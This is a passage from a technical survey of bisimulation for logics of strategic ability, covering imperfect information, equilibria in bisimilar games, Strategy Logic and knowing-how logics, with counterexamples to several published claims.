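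### When a strategy is common knowledge

In 2020, Belardinelli and colleagues changed the interpretation of ability instead. They motivated the change with the meeting example, in which she can go at once or wait an hour, and he can go at 3 pm or 4 pm local time.

| Situation | What succeeds | Who confuses it with what |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | (go, 4 pm) | she, with London in winter |
| London, winter | (go, 3 pm), (wait, 4 pm) | she, with Paris in winter; he, with London in summer |
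| London, summer | (go, 4 pm) | he, with London in winter |

Suppose they are in Paris in winter. Under the subjective reading they can meet: she goes at once, and he goes at 4 pm if they are in Paris and at 3 pm if they are in London. This plan works in both situations that either of them considers possible, so both know that it works.

But the plan relies on his choosing 3 pm if they are in London in winter. In that case, he could not rule out summer, when going at 3 pm would make him miss her, so he might well choose 4 pm. For all she knows, he is in that situation. She knows that the plan works, but she doesn't know that he knows it.

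Under the common knowledge reading, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at s if A has a uniform joint strategy that guarantees ψ from every state in the neighbourhood C(s). The two people then cannot be sure of meeting in any of the three situations. To meet in Paris, she must go at once. She must then do the same in London in winter, so he must choose 3 pm there, and the same choice fails in London in summer.

This reading separates both pairs of games that the other two readings failed to separate. Under it, the two agents can win at every state of the lenient game and at no state of the strict game. For a single agent, it coincides with the subjective reading, which already distinguishes l from l′. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ), which means "every member of A knows φ" under the subjective reading, now means that φ is common knowledge in A. Jamroga and van der Hoek proposed the reading in 2004, and Belardinelli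 and colleagues knew of no other work that had taken it up.

### Bisimulations between histories

The 2020 paper also gives the agents a complete memory, so strategies assign actions to histories, and a bisimulation relates histories instead of states. The neighbourhood C(h) contains histories of the same length as h. The clauses for atoms, knowledge and strategies are unchanged, except that atoms are evaluated at the last state of each history.

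The 2020 definition has no neighbourhoods clause, and without it the invariance theorem fails for ATL*. Suppose that a hidden lamp lights up red or green and then goes out. In one model, the agent next learns which colour it was, and in the other it does not. The agent then presses one of two buttons, which makes w true or false for good. After the lamp has gone out, no atom records its colour, so we can link every later history of one model to every later history of the other that agrees with it on w. This satisfies all the clauses of the 2020 definition. But only the agent who learns the colour can guarantee

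(Xred ∧ XXXw) ∨ (X¬red ∧ XXX¬w),

that is, make w true exactly if the lamp was red. The neighbourhoods clause excludes the relation, since it links one history to two that the better-informed agent can tell apart. With that clause restored, the invariance proof for memoryless agents carries over, because histories can play the part of states.

Conversely, Belardinelli and colleagues state that any two models are bisimilar for A if they satisfy the same A-formulas under the common knowledge reading. Their proof uses a bisimulation game with four players.

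### Why the game needs four players

In the ordinary bisimulation game, both players see exactly where the two pebbles are. Here, whoever chooses a uniform strategy must not know which history in a neighbourhood is the actual one, because the strategy has to be the same throughout the neighbourhood. But matching the results of the two strategies one by one requires knowing exactly where play has got to. Each side therefore has two members. I-Spoiler and I-Duplicator have imperfect information and choose strategies, while P-Spoiler and P-Duplicator have perfect information and choose histories.

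A round starts from a history h of one model and a history h′ of the other, with the same atoms.

1. I-Spoiler, who is told only the neighbourhoods C(h) and C(h′), picks one of the models and a uniform strategy for the coalition on its neighbourhood. Suppose it is a strategy σ on C(h).
2. I-Duplicator, who knows the neighbourhoods and σ, answers with a uniform strategy σ′ on C(h′).
3. P-Spoiler picks any history k′ in C(h′).
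4. P-Duplicator picks a history k in C(h), which must have the same atoms as k′.
5. P-Spoiler picks a history l′ that can come next after k′ if the coalition follows σ′.
6. P-Duplicator picks a history l that can come next after k if the coalition follows σ. It must have the same atoms as l′, and the next round starts from l and l′.

The Duplicators lose if one of them cannot make the required choice, and win if play goes on forever. If a bisimulation exists, they can always win, because the strategy simulator supplies the move in step 2, the knowledge clause supplies the one in step 4, and the strategies clause supplies the one in step 6.

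The 2020 paper claims that a win for the Duplicators also yields a bisimulation, but the game requires less than a bisimulation does. P-Duplicator chooses k after seeing σ, whereas a bisimulation fixes the pairs of states in advance. The model with states l and r and a copy in which the agent can only play L are a counterexample. If I-Spoiler chooses R in the original, I-Duplicator answers L, and P-Duplicator matches l in the copy with r in the original, and r with l, so each pair has the same result. If I-Spoiler chooses L, P-Duplicator matches l with l and r with r. The Duplicators win, but no fixed pairing of the states works for both L and R, so there is no bisimulation.

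### From a winning Spoiler to a formula

One side always has a winning strategy in this bisimulation game, although games with hidden information often leave neither side with one, as E's game with the hidden first move showed. In steps 3 and 4, the P-players choose afresh from the whole neighbourhoods, so the rest of the game does not depend on which histories in those neighbourhoods the round started from. A good choice for an I-player at one position is therefore good at every position that looks the same to her, so her lack of information does not put her at a disadvantage.

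The usual argument for games with open moves then applies. If the Spoilers have no winning strategy, the Duplicators can always move so that the Spoilers still have none, and the Duplicators win if play continues this way forever. Belardinelli and colleagues believe that this is the first class of games with several players, hidden information and infinite trees for which anyone has proved that one side must have a winning strategy.

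If the Spoilers have a winning strategy, there is a number of rounds within which they always win, since every player has finitely many choices at each step. We build the separating formula backwards from the last round. Let σ be I-Spoiler's choice there. Against each reply σ′, P-Spoiler has a history k′ and a next history l′ that P-Duplicator cannot match. Let α describe the atoms at k′ and β those at l′. The formula is

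⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⋀(Yα → ¬β),

with one conjunct for every reply σ′. The operator Y, "yesterday", refers to the previous step. The formula is true at h because the coalition can follow σ, which never leads from a history with the atoms α to one with the atoms β. It is false at h′ because every reply σ′ does allow such a step, from k′ to l′. For earlier rounds, we treat the formulas found so far as additional atoms and repeat the construction.

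In the lenient and strict games, the four starting states satisfy the same atoms, so the condition Yα is always met, and β holds exactly when p is false. The formula then reduces to ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Xp.

The theorem needs the "yesterday" operator Y because the formula must relate a result to the state it came from, and in ATL the formula after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X is evaluated only at the result. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore state the theorem for ATL with Y added. In ATL* one can write α → X¬β instead of X(Yα → ¬β), and they expect the theorem to hold there without Y, but leave the proof for later.

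The formula also assumes that one l′ defeats every k that P-Duplicator might have picked, but P-Spoiler chooses l′ after seeing k. The 2020 paper allows for this by replacing ¬β with a disjunction of one ¬β for each k. If the histories l′ have different atoms, the disjunction is always true, so it separates nothing.

This happens in the two coin games. P-Spoiler picks the history before the toss. If P-Duplicator answers with "heads under the cup", P-Spoiler lets the coin land tails, and if P-Duplicator answers with "tails under the cup", P-Spoiler lets it land heads. The Spoilers win, so no bisimulation exists. But the two games agree on every formula under the common knowledge reading, which for one agent is the subjective reading, so the theorem is false as stated.

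The construction works if the coalition contains all the agents and every joint action has a single result, because k′ and σ′ then determine l′. For such models, agreement on all formulas guarantees that the Duplicators win, but there may still be no bisimulation, as the game with l and r shows.

### Why no algorithm can decide the question

For memoryless agents, an algorithm can in principle try all relations between two finite models. For agents with complete memory, Belardinelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether two finite models are bisimilar for a given coalition. They reduce the halting problem to this question, adapting a construction by Dima and Tiplea. (According to Bozzelli et al. (2025), Dima and Tiplea proved in 2011 that one cannot decide in general what such agents are able to achieve, and research has since turned to restricted settings.)

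Given a Turing machine that starts on an empty tape, they build a game for three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 form the coalition. The construction works as follows:

1. Agent 3 secretly picks a cell of the tape or a border between two neighbouring cells. The rest of the play follows this one place through the machine's computation, with two rounds for each step of the machine.
2. Agents 1 and 2 report by their actions when the machine's head moves across. At some states, every report except the correct one leads to an error state. At the others, no report leads there directly.
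3. One of the two agents cannot tell a cell from the border on its left, and the other cannot tell it from the border on its right. An agent who has to report correctly at one place must therefore make the same report at the place next to it.

These constraints link each cell to the next along the whole tape. The only joint strategy that avoids the error state simulates the machine faithfully, and it exists if and only if the machine never halts.

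In a second, much simpler game, agents 1 and 2 can avoid the error state only by both always playing "ok". If the machine never halts, the two games are bisimilar for these agents, by a relation that matches correct reports with "ok" and all other reports with "not ok". If the machine halts, the agents can avoid the error state only in the simpler game, so an ATL formula distinguishes the games and there is no bisimulation. An algorithm that decided bisimilarity would therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

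If two finite models are not bisimilar, a program can discover this by checking longer and longer histories. Up to any given length, there are only finitely many relations and translations to try, and at some length none of them will work. If the models are bisimilar, the search never ends, so it cannot confirm that they are.

In that case, a person can still propose a relation, describe it by a rule that covers histories of every length, and prove the clauses by a general argument. The undecidability proof does this for every machine that runs forever. Algorithms also remain possible for special kinds of games, such as Gardy and Deng's for games in which every agent sees the actions of all the others. It converts each game into an equivalent one in which remembering the past tells an agent nothing beyond what it currently observes, and then looks for simulations between the converted games.

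## What bisimilar games may still differ in: equilibria and named strategies

In a game where each agent has its own goal, a Nash equilibrium assigns one strategy to each agent so that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that one of two bisimilar games may have a Nash equilibrium while the other has none. The result had already appeared in a 2017 conference paper of the same title.

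In these games, all agents see every state, and every joint action has exactly one result, so one strategy per agent determines a single play. Each agent i has a goal γᵢ, such as the temporal formula Fp, which the play either satisfies or does not. The strategies form an equilibrium if no agent whose goal fails could make it true by changing only its own strategy.

### Two deviators and one punisher

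Their example has three agents and two rounds. This version is slightly simpler than the original, in which agent 3 also influences the outcome of the first round.

1. Agents 1 and 2 each play a or b. If they play the same, nothing further happens. If they differ, play moves to a guessing state.
2. At the guessing state, agents 1 and 2 again each play a or b, while agent 3 guesses what one of them is playing. Agent 3 chooses whom to guess about. A wrong guess about agent 1 makes p true, a wrong guess about agent 2 makes q true, and a right guess changes nothing.

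Agent 1 wants p to become true at some point, agent 2 wants q to, and agent 3 wants neither ever to be true.

The large game has two guessing states, g₁ and g₂. Play reaches g₁ if agent 1 played b and agent 2 played a, and g₂ if they played the reverse. The small game has one guessing state, g. Linking g₁ and g₂ to g, and every other state to its counterpart, gives a bisimulation that matches arrows by name. It is therefore also an alternating bisimulation for every coalition, so the two games satisfy the same ATL* formulas.

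The large game has an equilibrium in which agents 1 and 2 both start with a, and agent 3 plans to guess about agent 2 at g₁ and about agent 1 at g₂. If agent 1 alone switches to b, play goes to g₁, where agent 3's guess cannot make p true. If agent 2 alone switches, play goes to g₂, where q cannot become true. Agent 3 already has what it wants, so it has no reason to change its plan.

The small game has no equilibrium, because for any three strategies some agent would do better by changing its own. If p or q becomes true, agent 3 guessed wrong and would do better by guessing right. If neither does, the agent who can gain depends on the guess that agent 3's strategy prescribes at g. If the guess is about agent 1, then agent 1 can differ from agent 2 in the first round, play the letter that agent 3 does not guess, and get p. If it is about agent 2, then agent 2 can get q in the same way.

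Agent 3 has to know whom to punish, and in the large game the state shows this. A strategy here is a function of the sequence of states visited, so it may prescribe different actions at g₁ and g₂ even though these states are bisimilar.

The proof for ATL* carries a coalition's strategy from one game to another by having the agents imagine plays, but that method does not work here. To keep agent 1 from achieving p, agents 2 and 3 would have to imagine a play through g₁, and to keep agent 2 from achieving q, agents 1 and 3 would have to imagine one through g₂. Agent 3 belongs to both coalitions, and at g it cannot tell which play to imagine.

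Therefore, no ATL* formula can express that these three goals admit an equilibrium. Software that checks formulas in a model usually begins by merging identical parts of the graph, which here would remove the equilibrium.

According to Gutierrez and colleagues, the failure extends to stronger kinds of equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can switch together so that every member gains. The equilibrium of the large game is strong, because p and q never both become true. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form an equilibrium from every history onwards. Neither guessing game has one, because some agent always wants to switch at a guessing state, so these games do not show the failure for this kind. The failure does appear in a variant where all three agents start by playing 0 or 1. If the sum is even, nothing happens, and if it is odd, agent 3 then picks p or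 q to become true.

- With one state for odd sums, there is no equilibrium. Suppose agent 3 would pick p there. If the sum is even, agent 1 wants to change its number, and if it is odd, agent 3 does. If agent 3 would pick q, agent 2 takes the place of agent 1.
- With two such states, all three can play 0. If agent 1's switch leads to one state and agent 2's to the other, agent 3 picks q in the first and p in the second. Agent 3 has already missed its own goal at both states, so it has no reason to pick differently.

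### What a strategy may depend on

Gutierrez and colleagues describe three other kinds of strategy, and bisimilar games match again under each. The table shows the results for the guessing games.

| A strategy may depend on | Large game | Small game |
|---|---|---|
| the states visited | equilibrium | none |
| the joint actions played | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| the atoms true at each step | none | none |
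| the states visited, but not on differences between bisimilar states | none | none |

Strategies that depend on the sequence of joint actions carry over between bisimilar games because the games allow the same sequences, provided that the bisimulation matches arrows by name and each joint action has one result. A function from these sequences to actions is therefore a strategy in one game exactly when it is a strategy in the other. The same strategies produce the same joint actions in both games, so the same atoms hold. If an agent benefits from switching strategies in one game, it benefits from the same switch in the other, so the two games have exactly the same equilibria. With these strategies, agent 3 can react to who played b in the small game.

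The same argument applies to strategies based on atoms, since bisimilar games also allow the same sequences of sets of atoms. This restriction is severe because the strategy must pick an action that is available in every state the sequence may have led to. If two states with the same atoms have no action in common, the agent may have no such strategy.

The last row requires an agent to act the same way after any two histories that are bisimilar state by state. Such a strategy carries over to the other game, where after each history the agent does what the original strategy prescribes after any bisimilar history. On finite models, the Hennessy-Milner theorem implies that agents under this condition can react to anything formulas can express about the states visited, which is usually more than which atoms are true there.

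Giving agents more information can add equilibria but never removes one. If an agent changes its strategy while its opponents' strategies stay fixed, the result is a single play, and an agent with less information can prescribe the same actions along that play. So if an agent could gain by switching to a finer strategy, it could already gain by switching to a coarser one.

Gutierrez and colleagues chose strategies based on joint actions for EVE, their software for finding equilibria. EVE checks whether a game has an equilibrium and whether a given formula is true in some or all of the game's equilibria.

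### Where state-based strategies are safe

With two agents and temporal goals, the existence of an equilibrium is invariant even if strategies depend on states. Two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when, for each agent whose goal fails, the other agent's strategy prevents that goal no matter what the first agent does. Each strategy has only one opponent, so imaginary plays suffice to carry both strategies over. Both agents imagine the equilibrium play for as long as the real play matches it. The new play then satisfies the same goals as the old one, and each strategy still prevents the goals it prevented before.

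When goals are about actions, bisimilar games can differ in whether an equilibrium exists. Gutierrez and colleagues show this with a pair of two-agent games like the following. Agent 1 enters a guessing state by a left or a right door, and agent 2 then makes a red or a blue guess about agent 1's next move. A wrong red guess counts as success for agent 1 only after the left door, and a wrong blue guess only after the right one. To be sure of preventing that success, agent 2 has to know which door agent 1 used, and a merged guessing state does not show this.

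State-based strategies are also safe, for any number of agents, in games where each agent controls some atoms of its own and acts by setting them. The atoms after each round show everybody's action, so two histories that are bisimilar state by state must be the same history. This leaves no irrelevant differences for a strategy to depend on. But in the guessing games, no atom records who played b.

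### Naming strategies

Strategy Logic can say that an equilibrium exists, because it has variables for strategies. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Strategies*, build its formulas from the temporal operators, quantifiers over strategies and an operator that assigns a strategy to an agent. Here ∃x and ∀x stand for the quantifiers, and (i, x)φ means that φ is true if agent i follows x. For three agents, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ becomes

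∃x ∀y ∀z (1, x)(2, y)(3, z)ψ,

and the existence of an equilibrium becomes

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ (1, x₁)(2, x₂)(3, x₃) ⋀ᵢ (∃y (i, y)γᵢ → γᵢ).

In the conjunct for agent i, the strategy y replaces xᵢ while the other agents keep theirs. The conjunct means that if i could reach its goal by switching, i already reaches the goal.

This formula is true in the large guessing game and false in the small one, so bisimilar games can satisfy different Strategy Logic formulas if strategies depend on states. If strategies depend on joint actions or on atoms instead, bisimilar games satisfy the same formulas. The proof is the usual induction on formulas, and the case of ∃x holds because the same functions serve as strategies in both games.

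Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2012), in *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic*, isolated a part of the logic that is invariant without any such change. In its one-goal formulas, each block of quantifiers governs a single assignment of strategies to all agents, followed by a single goal. These formulas go beyond ATL*. In one of their examples, a prisoner wants to escape by helicopter with the help of an accomplice who can see the guards:

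∃x ∀y ∃z (prisoner, x)(guards, y)(accomplice, z) F free.

The prisoner must commit to a strategy without knowing what the guards will do, but the accomplice can respond to them.

One-goal formulas have the same truth value in a game and in its unfolding, the tree whose states are sequences of joint actions. Games that are bisimilar by matching arrows by name have the same unfolding, so they agree on all one-goal formulas. The small guessing game has no equilibrium, but its unfolding has one because unfolding splits g in two, so no one-goal formula can express that an equilibrium exists.

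The difference is how many goals a strategy must serve. With a single goal, one can choose a strategy's action after each history by looking only at what the other strategies do along that history. In the equilibrium formula, x₃ appears in the conjuncts for agents 1 and 2, so its single action at g must work for both.

### A stricter bisimulation

Belardinelli, Dima and Murano (2018), in *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies*, keep strategies that depend on states and use a stricter bisimulation instead. They study a fragment in which each quantified strategy is immediately assigned to one agent, so ∃x always comes with some binding (i, x). The equilibrium formula can be written in this fragment. The fragment is as expressive as ATL* with strategy contexts, an extension of ATL* in which agents keep their current strategies when a formula quantifies over the strategies of another coalition.

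Their bisimulation links states with the same atoms. For each linked pair and each agent, it also says which of the agent's actions at one state correspond to which at the other. It has to meet two conditions:

- If all agents play corresponding actions at two linked states, the next states are linked.
- If a state t has partners s₁, …, sₖ, then for any actions α₁, …, αₖ that an agent might play at them, the agent has one action at t that corresponds to all of these. The same holds with the two games exchanged.

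The second condition rules out the link between the guessing games, because agent 3 can guess about agent 2 at g₁ and about agent 1 at g₂, but no single guess at g corresponds to both. The condition is meant to give every strategy in one game a counterpart in the other, and Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that bisimilar games satisfy the same formulas of the fragment.

The conclusion does not follow for agents with memory, though their definitions allow such agents. The condition concerns the actions an agent plays at different states, but an agent with memory can also play different actions at the same state after different histories. Suppose that g₁ and g₂ in the large game become waiting states, where no action matters, and both lead to one guessing state. The small game has a single waiting state that leads to its guessing state. The condition is easy to meet because nobody has a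 real choice in the waiting states and every other state has one partner. But agent 3 can remember which waiting state play passed through, so the large game still has an equilibrium and the small one has none. The theorem holds for strategies that depend only on the current state. For agents with memory, the condition has to apply to linked histories instead of linked states.

States that agree on all formulas of the fragment need not be bisimilar in this strict sense. Suppose a single agent moves to a state where it can make p true or false. In a second game, it can move to either of two copies of that state. The formulas agree, because with one agent each new quantifier replaces the only strategy in force. But the agent can make p true at one copy and false at the other, and no single action in the first game corresponds to that. Full Strategy Logic does separate the two games, by the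 formula

∃x (∃y (1, y)X(1, x)Xp ∧ ∃y (1, y)X(1, x)X¬p).

Full Strategy Logic can express that some strategy x, used after the first step, makes p true if that step went one way and false if it went another. The fragment cannot name x before that step and use it afterwards, so full Strategy Logic is strictly more expressive.

Letting agents share a strategy also adds expressive power. In the two-coin game, p becomes true if the coins match, and in a variant it becomes true if they differ. Swapping the names of agent 2's actions turns one game into the other, so formulas in which each agent has its own strategy cannot distinguish them. But the formula ∃x (1, x)(2, x)Xp, in which both agents follow the same strategy x, is true only in the first game. According to Belardinelli and colleagues, whether sharing adds expressive power had been an open question for years.

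For one-goal formulas, they use a weaker bisimulation, in which each action only needs a counterpart at each linked state taken separately. Games that agree on all these formulas need not be bisimilar in this weaker sense, contrary to their claim. A counterexample is the matching coins and a game where the agents each name one of three numbers and p becomes true if the numbers match. In both games, whoever chooses last decides whether p becomes true, and the games agree on all one-goal formulas. But in a weaker bisimulation, two of agent 1's three numbers, say 1 and 2, would have to correspond to the same side of the coin. If agent 2 names 1, then p becomes true when agent 1 names 1 and false when agent 1 names 2, although the corresponding coins show the same sides in both cases and so give p the same value.

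Belardinelli and colleagues also argue that a game stays bisimilar in the strict sense when one deletes a strictly dominated action, which always gives its player a lower payoff than some other action would. This cannot be right in general, because if only the dominated action leads to a certain outcome, the agents together can bring about that outcome before the deletion but not after it. By a standard theorem of game theory, the deletion preserves the equilibria, so two games can have the same equilibria without being bisimilar.

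### Finer bisimulations or blinder strategies

The guessing games can be read as evidence that bisimilarity is too coarse for game theory, since agents in these models can see whether they are in g₁ or g₂, and the relation ignores this difference even though it matters to the players. A finer relation would merge far fewer states, however. Under the strict condition, a state where some agent's choice makes a real difference cannot have two partners, because the agent could choose one way at the first and another way at the second. If agents have memory, this applies to histories, and almost nothing that happens before a real choice can be merged. For full Strategy Logic the known relation is stricter still, close to an isomorphism. With relations this strict, bisimulation would be of little use for making models smaller.

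Gutierrez and colleagues lean towards the other reading, that strategies should not depend on irrelevant differences, though they say they have no definite answer. They argue that agents who can only watch each other's behaviour are like outside observers, who cannot tell bisimilar states apart. An agent who acts differently at g₁ and g₂ is acting on information it does not have.

This reading is difficult to apply because the remedies give different results. If strategies depend on joint actions, both guessing games have an equilibrium, but under the other two remedies neither does. Choosing a remedy means deciding whether agent 3 can see who played b, which bisimilarity cannot determine. State-based strategies are no better at determining this, since they make the answer depend on whether the modeller happened to draw one guessing state or two.

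The second reading is therefore better whenever the modeller can say what the agents observe. If agent 3 sees the others' actions, strategies should depend on them. If a lamp is lit at g₁ and not at g₂, the model needs an atom for the lamp, and the two states are then no longer bisimilar. If agent 3 sees neither the actions nor a lamp, the equilibrium of the large game relies on information that agent 3 does not have.

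## Knowing how to reach a goal, and games given by their rules

Strategy Logic can name strategies, and bisimulations that preserve its formulas are so strict that they merge almost nothing. Logics of knowing how are much less expressive. Their main operator specifies only a starting condition and a goal, not the actions or what happens on the way, so a bisimulation for such a logic compares sets of states and whole plans and can ignore the steps in between.

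A model for these logics is a graph in which each arrow is labelled with a single action. An action may have several possible results, but no other agent interferes. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. For each agent i, the model groups the plans that i is aware of into sets of plans that i cannot tell apart. The formula Kh_i(φ, ψ) means that, given φ, agent i knows how to make ψ true. It is true if, for at least one of these sets, every plan in the set can always be completed from every φ-state and ends only in ψ-states. *Computational Aspects of Plan-Dependent Model Equivalence* (Areces, Fervari and Mondejar, 2026) studies this version. Wang's original 2015 logic has one agent, who may use any finite sequence of actions and can tell all of them apart.

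"Can always be completed" is stronger than "can be completed". Suppose a leads from s to either t or u, and b is available at t but not at u. The plan ab can then be completed only if a leads to t, so it does not meet the stronger condition.

The same plans must work from every φ-state, so this is *de re* knowledge. With K_i, one can combine two known facts into one, but this law fails for the operator here. As Fervari, Velázquez-Quesada and Wang (2021) note in *Bisimulations for Knowing How Logics*, someone who knows how to get drunk and how to prove a theorem need not know how to prove a theorem while drunk.

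### Clauses for sets of states

Whether Kh_i(φ, ψ) is true does not depend on the current state. The operator can express that φ is true at every state of the model, with the formula Kh_i(¬φ, ⊥). A plan that can always be completed must end at some state, and ⊥ is true at no state, so this formula is true only if there are no ¬φ-states to start from.

For a set X of states in one model, let Z[X] be the set of their partners in the other. A set of plans runs from X to T if every plan in it can always be completed from every state in X, and T is the set of all states where the plans can then end. A bisimulation Z between M and N has to satisfy these clauses:

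- atoms: linked states satisfy the same atoms;
- totality: every state of either model has a partner in the other;
- plan zig: if X is the set of states in M where some combination of atoms is true, and one of i's sets of plans runs from X to T, then one of i's sets of plans in N runs from Z[X] to some T′ contained in Z[T];
- plan zag: the same with M and N exchanged.

The plan clauses consider only sets X that a combination of atoms can define. This is enough because, within a given model, every formula picks out the same states as some combination of atoms. A formula Kh_i(φ, ψ) is true at every state of a model or at none, so ⊤ or ⊥ can replace it in that model.

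In the induction for invariance, suppose that Kh_i(φ, ψ) is true in M, and let X be the set of φ-states of M. By the induction hypothesis, all members of Z[X] satisfy φ. By totality, every φ-state of N has a partner in M, which must also satisfy φ, so Z[X] contains all the φ-states of N. Some set of i's plans runs from X to a set T of ψ-states. By plan zig, a set of plans in N runs from Z[X] into Z[T], and all states in Z[T] satisfy ψ. So Kh_i(φ, ψ) is true in N. Fervari and colleagues prove the converse for finite models of the single-agent logic, using the same argument with layers of conjunctions and disjunctions as for power bisimulation.

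### Two plans of different length

Areces and colleagues give an example of two bisimilar models with quite different plans:

- In M, action a leads from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ to s₄. The atom p is true at s₁ and s₂, and q at s₃ and s₄. The agent has one plan, aa.
- In N, action d leads from both t₁ and t₂ to t₃, and action e leads from t₃ to t₄. The atom p is true at t₁ and t₂, and q at t₃ and t₄. The agent has two plans, d and de, and cannot tell them apart.

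Let Z link all states that satisfy the same atoms. Combinations of atoms define four sets in each model: the p-states, the q-states, all states and the empty set. From the p-states, aa ends at s₃ or s₄, and d and de end at t₃ or t₄, so the clauses hold. From the q-states or from all states, neither agent's plans can always be completed, because aa gets stuck at s₄ if it starts at s₃, and d is not available at t₃. The clauses hold trivially for the empty set. So Z is a bisimulation, and both agents know how to get from p to q.

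Even a bisimulation that ignored the names of actions could not link the two models step by step, because s₁ leads to another p-state and neither t₁ nor t₂ does. But it does matter which plans the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent in N also could not tell d from dee, its only set of plans would include a plan that gets stuck at t₄, and Kh_i(p, q) would be false.

### Comparing five logics

Fervari and colleagues define bisimulations for five logics with a single agent, which differ in what counts as knowing how.

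| Logic | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| basic | a plan that can always be completed and ends only in goal states |
| with a constraint | the same, and the plan passes only through χ-states on the way |
| weak | a plan that ends only in goal states, where getting stuck counts as ending |
| strategic | a strategy that picks an action for each cell of indistinguishable states, always comes to an end, and ends only in goal states |
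| one-step | a single action that works at every state the agent cannot tell from the current one |

The last two logics also have the operator K for knowledge. Fervari and colleagues illustrate the strategic logic with a doctor who does not know whether a patient is allergic. If the patient has no allergy, pills are a cure and surgery is not an option. If the patient has the allergy, pills may fail, but surgery is certain to work. Since neither treatment is right in both cases, the doctor tests for the allergy before choosing.

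Fervari and colleagues use bisimilar models to compare the logics, showing, for example, that the basic logic cannot express constraints. If the agent may use any plan, the four-state chain M is bisimilar to a model with one p-state and a single arrow to a q-state. But in the smaller model the agent can get from p to q without passing through any intermediate state, and in M it cannot. The logic with constraints reduces to the basic logic when the constraint rules nothing out, so it is strictly more expressive.

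Weak knowing how is incomparable with both. This takes two pairs of models:

- From the start, a leads either to the goal, where nothing more can happen, or to a state from which a second a reaches the goal. In a second model, there is also an action b that leads straight to the goal. The agent weakly knows how to reach the goal in both models, because aa always ends there, and the models are bisimilar for the weak logic. In the basic logic the agent knows how only in the second model, since aa can get stuck.
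- From the start, a leads either to the goal or to a middle state. In one model, the middle state leads to the goal either at once or after one more step. In the other, a may lead from the middle state back to itself any number of times. Doing a three times is weakly enough in the first model, while no number is enough in the second. The basic logic cannot separate the two, because after one step from the start the agent may already be stuck at the goal, so no longer plan counts.

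The strategic and one-step logics are also incomparable. Only the one-step logic distinguishes a goal one step away from a goal two steps away. To show that the strategic logic also makes distinctions the one-step logic cannot, Fervari and colleagues use a pair of chains for each k, one that ends in a goal after k + 1 steps and one that has no goal. A one-step formula with k nested operators depends only on what is within k steps, so it cannot distinguish the chains in that pair, but a single strategic formula separates every pair.

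For the strategic logic, the clause requires that for each strategy in one model that always ends, the other model has one whose end states all have partners among the first strategy's end states. Because the clause requires a whole strategy at once, no proof has to assemble one from pieces, and the definition needs no clause about common knowledge neighbourhoods.

The printed clause for the one-step logic's operator S is wrong. Sφ means that some action has only results in which φ is true, whether or not the agent knows this, but the clause matches single arrows. Suppose the only action at s in one model can lead to a state with p or a state without p, while the other model has a separate action for each result. If the agent cannot tell s from a state where it can do nothing, all the printed clauses hold, yet Sp is true at s only in the second model. The clause should instead require that,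 for each action in one model, the other model has an action whose results all have partners among the first action's results. The comparisons of the five logics do not depend on this mistake.

### Checking and shrinking

The plan clauses refer to formulas, since X has to be definable. They are not circular like Demey's clause for conditional belief, because the atoms clause already ensures that related states agree on every combination of atoms. But an algorithm needs a condition on the model itself, so Areces and colleagues let X be any set that contains, along with each of its states, all states that satisfy the same atoms. In models with finitely many states, these are exactly the definable sets. With infinitely many states and atoms, the new clause can be stricter, because a state may differ in its atoms from every other state even though no single formula picks it out.

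Under the new definition, one only has to test the relation that links all states with the same atoms. If any bisimulation exists between two models, this relation is one too. It contains every other bisimulation, and by totality it gives the sets X the same partners.

The test is still hard, because the number of sets X can double with every additional combination of atoms. If the test fails, some set X shows it, and a computer can verify this quickly. The problem therefore belongs to coNP, the class of problems where every no-answer has a short certificate. Areces and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula of the form φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₘ, where each φⱼ is a conjunction of literals, is always true:

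1. The model has a state for each variable, and each state has an atom of its own. A set X of these states represents the assignment that makes exactly the variables in X true.
2. For each φⱼ there is a two-step plan. It can be completed from a variable's state unless φⱼ contains the negation of that variable, and it ends at the states of the variables that occur unnegated in φⱼ, or at an extra state e if there are none.
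3. From X, this plan can always be completed and stays within X and e exactly if the assignment makes φⱼ true.
4. A second model has one more plan, "test", which leads from each variable's state to itself or to e. From X it ends in X and e, so the first model can match it from X exactly if some φⱼ is true.

The two models are bisimilar if and only if some φⱼ is true under every assignment. A small adjustment covers the assignment that makes every variable false. The construction uses one agent, who can tell all its plans apart, and no plan is longer than two steps, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of sets X.

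If two finite models are not bisimilar, a short formula separates them. It either describes the atoms of one state or has the form Kh_i(φ, ψ), where φ and ψ are combinations of atoms. Nested Kh_i operators are never needed to tell finite models apart, though finding the right φ may take a long time.

Smallest models are easier to compute. Areces and colleagues merge all states with the same atoms and replace each set of plans with one new action. The action leads from one merged state to another if the plans can always be completed from every state merged into the first and can end in a state merged into the second. This reduces both M and N to a p-state with an arrow to a q-state. The procedure takes polynomial time, and no bisimilar model has fewer states than the result, since states with different atoms cannot be matched to the same state.

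The result is smallest only in its number of states. It may contain sets of plans that one could delete without changing whether any formula is true, and deciding whether a given set is superfluous is coNP-hard. In the reduction, "test" is superfluous exactly if the propositional formula is always true.

Another option is to merge states that are bisimilar in the ordinary sense. This keeps the original actions and plans, and fast algorithms exist for it, but it may leave more states. In one example from Areces and colleagues, this method reduces six states to four, while the other method reduces them to three.

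### Games written as rules

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and has to play it without further help. The rules are written in Game Description Language (GDL), a logic-based language with a few keywords such as "legal", "next" and "terminal". A typical rule of tic-tac-toe is that a cell contains x at the next step if it is blank and white marks it now. According to *Formal Aspects of Strategic Reasoning and Game Playing* (Perrussel, Mittelmann and Murano, 2024), the rules of chess take around a thousand lines.

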